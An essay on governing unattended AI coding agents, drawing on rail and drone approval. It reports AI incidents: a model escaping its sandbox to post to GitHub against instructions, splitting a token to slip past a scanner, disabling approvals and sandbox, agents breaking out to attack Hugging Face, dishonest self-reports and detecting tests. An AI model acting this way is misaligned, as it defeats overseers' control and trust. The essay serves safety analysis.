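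Anthropic argues that regulations requiring people to approve every action would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". Anthropic sells agents and would gain from fewer interruptions, but the survey evidence gives its argument some support.

The objection is persuasive about approving hundreds of routine actions but less so about approval in general, because much of the weakness may come from the number of prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two systems for the same coding agent, one that sends its reviewer about five actions a day and one that sends about 500. The reviewer is likely to read a dangerous action carefully if it is one of five, but may not if it is one of 500. If so, a team with a tired approver could send her fewer actions to review instead of dismissing her.

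Even a weak checker can be valuable if she catches what the other safeguards miss. Suppose an agent attempts 100 dangerous actions in a year. An automated reviewer misses 17 of them, and an engineer working alone would miss 40. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss about seven (40% of 17), so removing the engineer raises the number that get through from seven to 17. If she catches only actions the reviewer also catches, removing her changes nothing. If she knows things the reviewer doesn't and so catches everything it misses, removing her raises the number from zero to 17. Her miss rate is 40% in all three cases, so it isn't enough to determine how many more dangerous actions would get through without her.

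The team has to measure this before it removes her. It could run the automated reviewer alongside the engineer for some weeks, recording the reviewer's decisions without acting on them, and then examine every disagreement. Metros in Nuremberg and Paris had a similar opportunity while driven and driverless trains shared a line. Real dangerous actions may be too rare for a useful count, so the team could also plant harmless imitations among the prompts, including some that look dangerous only to a person who knows the project. But an engineer who expects planted prompts will probably read more carefully than usual.

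She also needs to record why she refuses an action. Salerno and colleagues note that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference, and that refusing one action is different from ruling out a whole approach. A log of only "yes" and "no" would not capture either distinction, and an automated reviewer trained on it could copy a tired person's habits.

As with trains, the choice of baseline matters. Almost any filter will look good compared with an engineer at the end of a day of 500 prompts, but matching the same engineer reading five well-explained prompts would be much harder. The results may also differ by function. The engineer might add no protection against hostile instructions but still be the only one who notices when the agent has misunderstood the task, in which case the team could automate the first check and keep her for the second.

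## Who decides today that an AI agent may work without human approval?

An engineer's coding agent can work overnight without her approval only if its developer offers a mode that allows this, as Anthropic did with auto mode. Her employer may forbid that mode or limit it to certain systems. If the employer has no rule, she can often turn off the approval prompts herself.

Each of them has only part of the information needed for a sound decision. The developer has test results on how often its automated reviewer misses a dangerous action but has never seen the customer's files. The employer's IT department knows which systems have backups, and the engineer knows which folder holds the only copy of the records. Yet the engineer can change the setting without consulting the other two.

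### Does any official rule require a fresh assessment?

A drone company that moves its pilot to an office needs the FAA's permission because the pilot will no longer see the drone. There is no well-established example of a law or official framework that similarly requires a new assessment of an AI agent just because a human no longer approves its actions. One may exist in the details of a national law or an industry's regulations. A general duty could also cover the change. For example, a British metro that used an agent for safety work would have to review its risk assessment if removing the approver changed the risks significantly.

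The official guidance on AI agents is voluntary. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, launched in January 2026, advises organisations to choose points at which a person must approve an agent's actions, such as before an irreversible one. NIST, the US standards agency, has begun work on standards for agents' security and identity. A company that follows such guidance may well reassess an agent before it stops requiring human approval, but it doesn't need anyone's permission to make that change.

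Binding rules tend not to be written for AI agents. American guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI, according to Liu and colleagues. The EU AI Act, which they consider the closest thing to a binding framework, requires developers of high-risk systems to make human oversight possible, but it predates the widespread use of agents.

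Rules for the largest developers focus on the model. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI applies the framework's risk process to certain models it has released, and in some cases to models used internally that might get around oversight. A customer who turns off approval prompts does not change the model or its release.

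OpenAI's latest proposal would also tie assessment to the model's abilities. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, want companies to show that they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Altman and Brockman would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A new model could therefore need an assessment even if people still approved everything it did, but removing human approval from an older model would not trigger one.

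The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. In earlier policy papers, OpenAI argued against giving that power to an official body. It wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, to evaluate the most capable models and recommend safeguards, but "not to approve or block deployments", as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reported that OpenAI also said the international standards it proposed in September would not automatically create licensing or approval requirements.

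A court could still impose an outside check. Florida's attorney general has asked for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party approves its safeguards, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The blogger doesn't doubt that the incidents behind the request were serious or that OpenAI should do more, but isn't sure the lawsuit has merit.

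### OpenAI withdraws a model from its own staff

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes how the company paused internal use of a model and later restored it. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, it had announced that the model had disproved a mathematical conjecture by Paul Erdős. OpenAI limited staff access to the model and monitored its use, but the model still behaved in ways the company's existing tests hadn't revealed.

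In one evaluation, the model worked on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the benchmark's own instructions asked for submissions on the public website GitHub. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then submitted its results to GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but stopping the agent could not make the results private again because other participants had already seen them. Six later record-setting entries cite the submission.

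In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, a password-like string of characters. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while its program was running, so the scanner never processed the whole token. An engineer who approved commands one at a time might have missed this too. OpenAI points out that each step can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the overall outcome.

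OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It also trained the model to retain its instructions better during long sessions and made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done. A new monitor reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. The user then handles exceptions, much as controllers do on an unattended metro, though the British rail regulator would also want a written record of the cause.

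To test the monitoring, OpenAI reran a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

One of the missed actions shows that an agent can remove the human approver by itself. The model started a second session of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with an option that turns off both the approval prompts and the sandbox, although it could have done the job without that option. In another missed case, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out before running. OpenAI's "low-severity" rating may fit the results, but a regulator might have given more weight to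 what the model attempted.

Several of OpenAI's steps resemble those in a regulator's approval process. The company limited who could use the model, withdrew access when the evidence changed, asked for new safeguards, tested them, and then renewed permission with monitoring. The FAA likewise grants waivers for a stated operation under stated conditions, and Rio Tinto moved its driverless trains in stages from supervised to unsupervised journeys.

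The main difference is that OpenAI both built the model and decided that access to it could resume. It also chose the tests, rated the failures and benefited from having the model back in use. A European railway also formally accepts its own changes, but an independent assessor must first report on the evidence. OpenAI's account mentions no outsider with a comparable role, and nobody outside the company had to agree before access resumed.

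The evidence is also weaker than a safety case would require. OpenAI gives no catch rate and no pass mark, so a reader can't tell whether the safeguards caught 60% or 95% of the unwanted actions. The test used known failures, which the model didn't necessarily repeat each time. The test shows that the safeguards work better against incidents like the old ones, but the greater worry is an agent that finds a new way around the safeguards.

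Still, a company that approves its own models can also reject them. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which would have replaced a model less than a month old, partly because of how the new model behaved. According to the Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi, it was less honest about what it had done and would push ahead with a task without asking the user's permission. Altman called the decision part of the "normal course" of business.

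### Safety cases for training runs

An agent may act without approval long before any customer uses it. During reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks without anyone approving each action first, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent used a gap in its internet restrictions to query a public chatbot.

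On 29 September, OpenAI published guidelines for making such training safer. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they cover the model's alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend), containment and monitoring. Staff would check the training tasks for flaws that reward cheating, use partly trained models to probe the sandbox for weak points, and keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions. A live monitor would alert a person on call and automatically pause a run before it caused harm.

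OpenAI eventually wants the documentation for a training run to become a safety case, but in September it called this an "aspirational north star". It said a safety case for an AI model would be hard to make as rigorous as one for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. By 18 November it had introduced safety cases into its process, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

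Under the guidelines, staff would record dissenting views before a run, and senior leaders would approve it. The blogger thezvi lists the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist as approvers. Requiring several approvals helps if one approver is overconfident, but all three work for the company that wants the run to continue. thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that the approvers don't all come from one level of management.

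A safety case for training also doesn't solve the engineer's problem. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases apply to a given context, and OpenAI's September guidelines excluded both internal and external deployment. A case that a model can't escape a training cluster with no internet connection is little evidence that the model can safely manage a customer's database overnight.

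OpenAI has separate checks for deployment. For GPT-6 Astra, it introduced a compulsory alignment evaluation before wider use by its staff. Under the process it described in November, a model must pass one safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before going to customers. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

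Both reviews take place before a model gains wider access, so the model has already passed them if a customer turns off the approval prompts six months after release. OpenAI says it now monitors its frontier models in most external settings. This could catch some of the problems a human approver would have caught, but not those that only the approver knew enough to recognize.

### What the outside assessors will examine

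Anthropic promised in September to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement covering internal controls and outside auditors.

OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November, with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describe what each organisation will do.

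| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits on the first assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Unwanted behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its tests and monitors missed | One training run; the scope of a second assessment, of monitoring, is not yet agreed |
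| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Apollo's work comes closest to addressing whether agents may work unattended. Apollo will look for attempts to subvert OpenAI's safeguards during internal use and check whether a monitor could detect the reasoning behind them. If monitors often missed that reasoning, OpenAI would have a strong reason to keep people involved.

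Apollo has some protection against pressure from OpenAI. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although it can reveal that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

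Critics say this falls well short of employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, notes in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. She says these conversations matter because employees can point out what an assessor has missed. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

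Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often also approves the members of the assessment teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the article also identifies a practical problem that better access would not solve. METR staff and another researcher spent six days on site investigating the attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on the AI company Hugging Face in July, and had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. One of the investigators said the AI analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

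These assessors can make OpenAI's claims easier to check, but their announced job is to investigate and report, not to grant permission. According to thezvi, none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. A rail regulator, by contrast, focuses on whether the operator can keep the commitments in its safety management system.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It could set common terms for assessors' access, so that each assessor doesn't have to negotiate its own with the company it is assessing.

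### A certificate for the level of autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue autonomy certificates for AI agents. Each certificate would state the highest of their five autonomy levels at which an agent may operate, given its AI model, prompts, tools and operating environment. The issuer could be a government agency, a non-profit organisation such as METR or a private company.

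The developer would give the issuer a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case" setting out evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The issuer would run its own private tests. If the agent passed, the certificate would be stored with its technical details, where other developers and agents could read it. If it failed, the developer would have to revise the agent or the case and try again.

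For the engineer's coding agent, a level 4 certificate would mean the issuer had found that the agent asks for approval before consequential actions. If the agent also had a setting that turned off every approval, it could operate at level 5, so the developer would presumably have to remove the setting or apply for a level 5 certificate. A body outside both companies would then decide whether the agent may work without approval, which the engineer now decides in a settings menu.

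The certificate would not show that the agent was safe. A level 4 agent might always ask for approval and get it from a user who no longer reads the prompts. Feng and colleagues suggest using an autonomy case as part of a safety case. For example, evidence that an agent reliably consults its user could support an argument that it is safe for high-stakes work, but the developer would still need evidence that the user's answers prevent harm.

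A certificate would also be least informative for agents that work without any approval. It sets an upper limit on autonomy, and level 5 is the highest level, so a level 5 certificate would set no effective limit. Before letting an agent work overnight, a company would need evidence about what replaces the human approver, which the certificate is not designed to provide.

Changes to the agent's technical specification or environment could void the certificate. Feng and colleagues give the example of adding a tool that can alter a database, which creates new situations where the agent should ask for approval. Moving an agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard could also change how it works with its user. The developer would have to submit the updated agent and a new case, though the issuer could review minor updates faster.

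This rule would cover changes that a company might otherwise treat as routine, but it could be expensive when developers replace their models every few months. Its effect would depend largely on who decided whether an update was minor.

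## Which parts of rail and drone approval carry over to AI agents, and which do not?

Researchers have often looked to older industries for ways to make AI safer. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews this work and finds that people who write about national safety rules for AI are fairly optimistic that proven methods from nuclear power, civil aviation, medicines and finance will work for AI with some changes. Critics reply that such methods work only when engineers understand the machine, and that nobody yet understands a large AI model that well.

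The two sides are partly discussing different things, because only some parts of an approval process depend on how the machine works. Before a company stops asking an engineer to approve an agent's actions, it can list what she does, whatever AI model the agent uses. It is much harder to predict the agent's next 10,000 actions from its last 10,000.

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) compares seven kinds of system, including driverless trains, drones and software assistants. It rates driverless trains as potentially very harmful but heavily regulated, with decisions of medium complexity. It rates software assistants as having low to medium potential for harm, very complex decisions and little regulation. That harm rating now looks too low for a coding agent that can change a company's databases, but software assistants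 still make more complex decisions than driverless trains do.

### Listing what the approver does

Fisher and colleagues suggest starting with what a person must prove to get a licence for the job, then adding the abilities that examiners take for granted. No rule requires pilots to keep checking that the aircraft has both wings, because any pilot would notice if one came off. Software would detect the loss only if its designers had anticipated it. They also cite a flight on which an engine exploded and set off many seemingly unrelated alerts, but the pilot worked out what had happened and landed safely.

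An engineer doesn't need a licence to approve an agent's commands, so her company would have to start with the second step. It could ask her which commands she has refused and why, and which ones she would refuse without having to think. It should be careful about using a written exam to test software that would replace her. Written exams work for people because they can't memorise every answer, but software might memorise them all and still fail to apply them.

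The main weakness of a hazard list is that it will be incomplete. According to Fisher and colleagues, certification often assumes that a system has a finite, unchanging set of hazards and that engineers can identify them all beforehand. These assumptions are unsafe for an agent that can attempt almost any job its tools allow. Even the designers of the Yokohama trains, which did one simple job, overlooked the need to check that a train was moving the right way.

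An incomplete list of what could go wrong is still better than none, and a company can shorten the list by limiting what the agent can do. If the agent can't send email, nobody has to list the ways an email could go wrong. This part of the railway method therefore carries over well, and works best for agents with few tools.

### Setting a standard before the test

Railways compare an automated system with the people it replaces. A company could likewise compare an AI agent with the engineer who approves its actions, but matching a tired engineer who approves almost everything would prove very little. The company could instead set a fixed limit, such as fewer than one serious failure in 10,000 tasks. The review of nuclear analogies describes a similar proposal by Wasil, "affirmative safety", which would require developers to show that certain risks are below thresholds set in advance.

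The standard should require a minimum amount of useful work as well as limit failures. Fisher and colleagues point out that an automated air traffic control system could prevent every collision by grounding all the planes. Likewise, a coding agent that refused every request would have a perfect safety record.

The company must also decide what counts as a task. Suppose the agent updates ten programs each night, and the limit is one failure in 10,000 tasks. If the company counts the whole night's work as one task, the limit allows one bad night in 10,000. If it counts each program separately, the limit allows about ten bad nights in 10,000. Railways avoid much of this problem by measuring failures per hour.

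The definition of a serious failure needs the same care. For the coding agent, it might include permanently losing customer data, sending private data outside the company, or taking a paid service down for more than an hour. Without a definition, people may call a failure minor just because nobody complained.

### Limiting where the agent may work

A company can restrict an agent to one code repository, a test server and a short list of tools, just as the FAA can restrict a drone to one power line, in daylight and below a stated height. Such limits also reduce the amount of proof needed for approval. In an example from Fisher and colleagues, an autopilot that operates only at cruising altitude doesn't need proof that it can land.

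It is harder to draw a boundary around an agent's work than around a drone's flight. Anyone with a map can see whether a drone has left its area, but an agent with a web browser can reach much of the internet without leaving its computer. Written instructions are also open to interpretation. An agent told to "work only on the website" might reasonably decide that fixing the website requires a change to the billing system.

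The company can deal with some of this by restricting the agent's access instead of relying on instructions. If the agent's account can't change the billing system, how the agent interprets "the website" matters less. But the company also needs a plan for jobs that cross the boundary. The Office of Rail and Road expects a railway to have equipment, rules and infrastructure to manage a train's transition from an unattended area to one with a lower grade of automation. Similarly, an agent could prepare the billing change and leave it for the engineer to make in the morning.

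### Asking somebody independent to check

A company that wants to save its engineer's time has a reason to see the evidence too favourably. An independent check helps correct that bias, whether the evidence concerns a train, a drone or an agent.

A small software company can't afford to hire outside assessors every time it changes a setting, but an in-house check can be enough, as it is for British metros. The company could ask an engineer from another team to check a low-risk agent and hire an outsider only when a failure could seriously harm customers. Aviation software rules also require more independence when the possible consequences are worse, according to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026).

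A more serious objection is that the assessor has no agreed standard to use. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the rail industry can't check whether an algorithm complies until it has suitable standards for AI. It describes the aerospace and car industries as more advanced, but Zietsman reports that aviation's first dedicated AI standard was still in development, with a target date of December 2026. Transport therefore probably doesn't yet have a finished method for approving learned models that AI developers could adopt.

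The assessor could still check whether the list of functions is plausible, whether the agent's access matches the written limits, and whether anyone has successfully restored the backups. They could also reject vague safeguards, such as Zietsman's example of an instruction to "review outputs before accepting them", which leaves out what to compare the outputs with and what to do if they fall short.

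### Expanding in stages

Rio Tinto ran its trains with drivers on board before running them without, and the FAA prefers small operations before large ones. Airlines and aircraft makers seem to have been similarly cautious with AI. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021) summarises a study which found that aviation used AI for jobs such as predicting maintenance and planning routes, rather than for full control of a flight.

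A coding agent could start by reading files and suggesting changes. Later it might edit files that version control can restore, then change a test database, and only after that work on customer data.

Success at one stage may be weak evidence about the next. An agent that edits web pages well could still be dangerous with a database. The engineer supervising a trial may also prevent accidents, as the drivers could on Rio Tinto's early journeys, so the company should count every dangerous action she stops as a failure. If she stops three dangerous actions in 12,000 supervised tasks and there are no accidents, the best estimate is that the agent attempts something dangerous once in 4,000 tasks, whereas counting only accidents would give a rate of zero.

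The company should also write down beforehand what would send the agent back a stage, because turning approvals on again may otherwise be difficult after months of faster work.

### Reporting incidents and withdrawing permission

An engineer who finds that an agent has deleted a customer's files should report it, and the company should then decide whether the agent may keep working alone. But staff have a reason to keep quiet if a report could end a permission that everybody finds convenient. An engineer who chose the agent's settings may also worry about being blamed.

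Aviation separates incident reporting from blame and gives investigations to an independent body. *Beyond Training* (2026) supports a proposal by Chatzipanagiotis to improve incident reporting under the EU AI Act in the same way. It argues that operators, regulators and investigators should be separate, because otherwise operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. A company can do something similar on a small scale by promising not to punish people for honest reports, while still suspending the agent.

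Investigators of an AI incident need different evidence from those who examine a damaged train. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR asks that investigators be able to run every model involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for signs of similar behaviour. A customer can't provide most of this, so the developer would have to keep the exact model and records even after it stopped selling that version.

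Withdrawing permission may be easier for agents than for trains or drones. A developer that runs an agent on its own computers could disable unattended work for every customer within minutes. It couldn't do this for a model that customers download and run themselves.

### Why a sandbox isn't a railway fence

Fisher and colleagues note that many driverless railways have barriers along the route and a layout that makes collisions between trains physically impossible. They reported in 2020 that Nuremberg's driverless system had run for over a decade without an accident. In Britain, the rail regulator doesn't let unattended trains keep running as normal once somebody is known to be on the track. Drones have less protection, but an operator can at least choose a route with little other traffic.

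Agents often have to read web pages, emails and files that strangers have written, and some of those strangers are hostile. This changes the calculation of risk. Suppose a scanner misses one hidden instruction in 100. If an attacker can try 300 different versions, and the scanner has an independent 1% chance of missing each one, the probability that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.95.

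A scanner that looks 99% reliable would therefore fail about 95% of the time against this attacker, who keeps trying until they find a weakness. Physical faults such as worn cables and dirty lenses don't involve that kind of deliberate search.

Railways have attackers too. The Office of Rail and Road wants unattended systems to be as secure "as practicable" against outside interference. Operators must monitor for attempts to gain access, test their defences regularly and have a plan to prove the system safe after an attempt. Companies can use all these measures for agents. But an agent that answers customers' emails has to read what strangers send, so a company can't shut strangers out the way a railway can shut them out of its control system.

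A sandbox has to contain an AI agent even if the agent looks for a way out, whereas a railway fence only has to keep people away from the train.

Isolation of this kind failed at OpenAI in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models in internal security tests got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt's 2026 summary of the same title reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised channel. One OpenAI team had seen an agent with forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant the May sighting was.

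The models were working on hacking tasks with reduced safeguards, so the incident doesn't show how often an ordinary coding agent would escape. But it does show that a company can't assume a sandbox will isolate an agent when it argues that the agent is safe. The company needs to test the sandbox with the agent it plans to use, watch for unexpected connections, and have a second safeguard in case the first fails. Feng and colleagues suggest that developing a fully autonomous agent may be justified in a closed environment where its actions can't affect the outside world, but that argument works only if the environment stays closed.

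### What happens after it stops?

Stopping a train doesn't end an emergency, so the British regulator requires an evacuation plan, with timings, for every part of the line. It also says passengers should not have to stay on a stationary train for long. If a train breaks down, one option is a "limp home" mode. Drones and AI agents need different preparation.

| | Usual safe state | What can still go wrong | What must be ready |
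|---|---|---|---|
| Unattended train | Standing still with the brakes on | Fire, stranded passengers, people climbing onto the track | An evacuation plan, working intercoms and a way to move the train |
| Drone out of sight | On the ground in a clear place | It lands on somebody or meets another aircraft on the way down | A planned route and landing places |
| Coding agent | No further actions, with all data complete and usable | A half-finished change, or a program the agent started that keeps running | Backups, steps for undoing the work, and a person who can finish it |

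Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database one at a time, deleting each original after copying it. If an engineer stops it after 4,000 records, neither database is complete, and a billing program that reads only the old one will miss 4,000 customers.

A safer method is to copy all the records, check the copies, switch the billing program to the new database, and delete the originals only after the engineer confirms that everything works. If the agent stops during the copying, the old database is still complete and in use by the billing program. Many databases can also group several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do.

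Stopping after a fault doesn't work for every agent task. If an agent stops halfway through emailing 10,000 customers about a price change, nobody can unsend the first 5,000 emails. If the emails are correct, an engineer might be right to let the agent finish, though it would be strange to let a train keep running after a serious fault.

Stopping an AI agent partway through a job can damage a company's database, even if the off switch works perfectly. Planning a safe stop for every job would take a lot of work, but the company can concentrate on jobs that are hard to reverse. It should then practise stopping those jobs at points where an interruption could cause damage.

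### Rules that engineers can analyse

Engineers can write a signalling rule precisely, for example that a signal must never let a train enter an occupied section of track. They can check the rule using model checking, in which software examines every possible sequence of events in a mathematical model of the system. If the rule can fail, the software produces an example showing how. Fisher and colleagues say that railways use formal proof only for their most critical functions, mainly signalling and braking, because it is expensive and complicated. The result also depends on whether the model matches the real railway.

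Engineers have no similar way to prove that a large AI model will never delete the wrong folder. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and no line of code contains a rule about folders that they could check. European aviation researchers, quoted by Zietsman, describe the link between requirements and implementation in such systems as "statistical rather than deterministic". Aviation rules for ordinary software also treat code that serves no stated requirement as a fault, even if it works. A general-purpose AI model can do far more than any particular job requires.

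*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to argue against treating AI tests like car crash tests. A car that protects its passengers at 100 km/h should also protect them at any lower speed, because engineers understand the physics. There is no comparable theory for AI models, so a safe answer to one question doesn't guarantee a safe answer to a slightly different version.

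One study tested 11 models on 160 harmful requests, each worded in 20 ways, for a total of 35,200 answers. Changes as small as using capital letters could turn a refusal into a dangerous answer. For most models, the safety score varied by at least five percentage points between wordings, and for one by as much as 20.

The largest of these models was small by current standards, and the study tested answers to questions rather than an agent's actions. Newer models may be more consistent, but the theory would still be missing, so the argument against relying only on tests remains strong.

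Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that high-risk uses must keep a person involved, with audits of what the system does in practice. That is a reasonable default, but human approval is often a weak safeguard. They recognise the danger that people will approve everything automatically, and want research on ways to keep reviewers engaged.

Companies can also leave fewer safety decisions to the model. Ordinary software can enforce a rule that the agent's account cannot delete anything from the customer database, and engineers can analyse that rule much as they would a signalling rule. It works whatever the model does, provided the agent can't change the rule or use another account. Fixed rules are less useful for judging whether "clean up this folder" means deleting the old files or sorting them. Where that judgement matters to safety, the company would still need to test the model or have a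 person decide.

### How many tasks without a failure?

The statistical rule used for trains and drones also applies to AI agents. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent fails seriously in at most one in 10,000 tasks requires about 30,000 tasks without a serious failure. If the true rate were one in 10,000 and tasks were independent, the probability of no serious failures in 30,000 tasks would be 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%.

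At 200 tasks a day, this takes 150 days. If one failure occurs, the company needs about 47,000 tasks in total, or 237 days, for the same confidence. The standard is still not especially strict, because an agent that failed once in 10,000 tasks would have a serious failure every 50 days on average.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, 60 days after Opus 5. An agent using Opus 5 would have completed 12,000 tasks in that time. Even if none had failed, this would show only that the failure rate was below one in 4,000.

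A larger company running ten agents at the same speed would complete 30,000 tasks in 15 days, and a developer that combined results from all its customers might need only minutes. Railways can't gather evidence this fast because they can't quickly add thousands of trains. But the combined figure would describe an average customer, and it might be of little use to a company that keeps the only copy of its records in an ordinary folder. As with railway safety cases, the developer could supply general evidence about the product, and each customer would add evidence about its own systems.

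The number of tasks that provide useful evidence can also be much smaller than the total, because a company learns less from an agent making the same small edit to 1,000 web pages than from 1,000 different jobs. If reviewers notice only half of all serious failures, then finding none in 30,000 tasks supports an upper limit of one serious failure per 5,000 tasks.

Tests also provide less evidence if the model can detect them and behaves more carefully when it does. Suppose it detects 27,000 of 30,000 tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 3,000 provide evidence about its normal behaviour, so they support a limit of one in 1,000. If it detects every test, the results provide no such evidence.

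An AI model might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. Transport regulators have faced a deliberate version of this problem. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that its engineers had written to detect emissions tests and reduce pollution during them. European regulators now also measure emissions on the road.

Supervised work on real tasks is the closest equivalent to a road test. The company should keep the agent's instructions as similar as possible with and without supervision, because the agent might behave differently once a line such as "An engineer will approve every action" is removed.

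### What evidence survives a new model?

When a company replaces the model, it doesn't have to discard everything it knows.

| Evidence from the old model | Use with the new model |
|---|---|
| List of the approver's functions | Keep it, unless the agent gets new tools or jobs |
| Proof that access rules work | Keep it if the rules and the software behind them are unchanged |
| Timed recovery from backups | Keep it if the agent can reach the same systems |
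| Sandbox tests | Repeat them, because a more capable model may find a new way out |
| Miss rate of the automated reviewer | Measure it again, because the new model may make different mistakes |
| Past incidents | Turn them into tests and run them on the new model |
| Count of failure-free tasks | Start again |

Evidence about the surroundings stays valid longer than evidence about the model's behaviour, which is another reason to rely on access rules and backups where possible. Tests may also need to change, as Fisher and colleagues warn that those written for one version of a system might not be reusable for the next.

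A company could give a new model some credit for the old model's record instead of restarting the count, but it has no obvious way to decide how much. Even if the new model makes fewer mistakes overall, it could still make a new kind of serious mistake.

Zietsman takes a rule for a similar problem from DO-330, an aviation standard for the software tools that engineers use when certifying aircraft. If neither the tool nor its surroundings change, its approval stands. If only the surroundings change, the applicant must show that the new ones are equivalent. If the tool changes, it needs approval again, but an analysis of the change may show that some of the earlier evidence is still valid. Even a change that looks small matters if it affects something the approval relied on.

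Zietsman wants the written instructions that govern an AI agent to include similar expiry conditions. He is promoting his own framework for writing such documents, and a well-written document doesn't ensure that the agent will follow it. The aviation rule would still be useful here because it puts the burden on whoever wants to continue, so an approval doesn't stay in force just because nobody has reviewed it.

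A company could also plan for model changes. Zietsman notes that the US Food and Drug Administration has a scheme in which manufacturers of medical AI describe future changes and the performance limits that would require a new submission. For a coding agent, the plan could list the tests a new model must pass and require human approval until it passes them.

In the meantime, the old model could keep working overnight on its approved tasks while the new one works under supervision during the day. This gives the company time to collect evidence, but the developer may withdraw the old model, and attackers have longer to learn its weaknesses. If new models came out every 60 days, a company that required 150 days of evidence would approve each one only after two newer models had come out.
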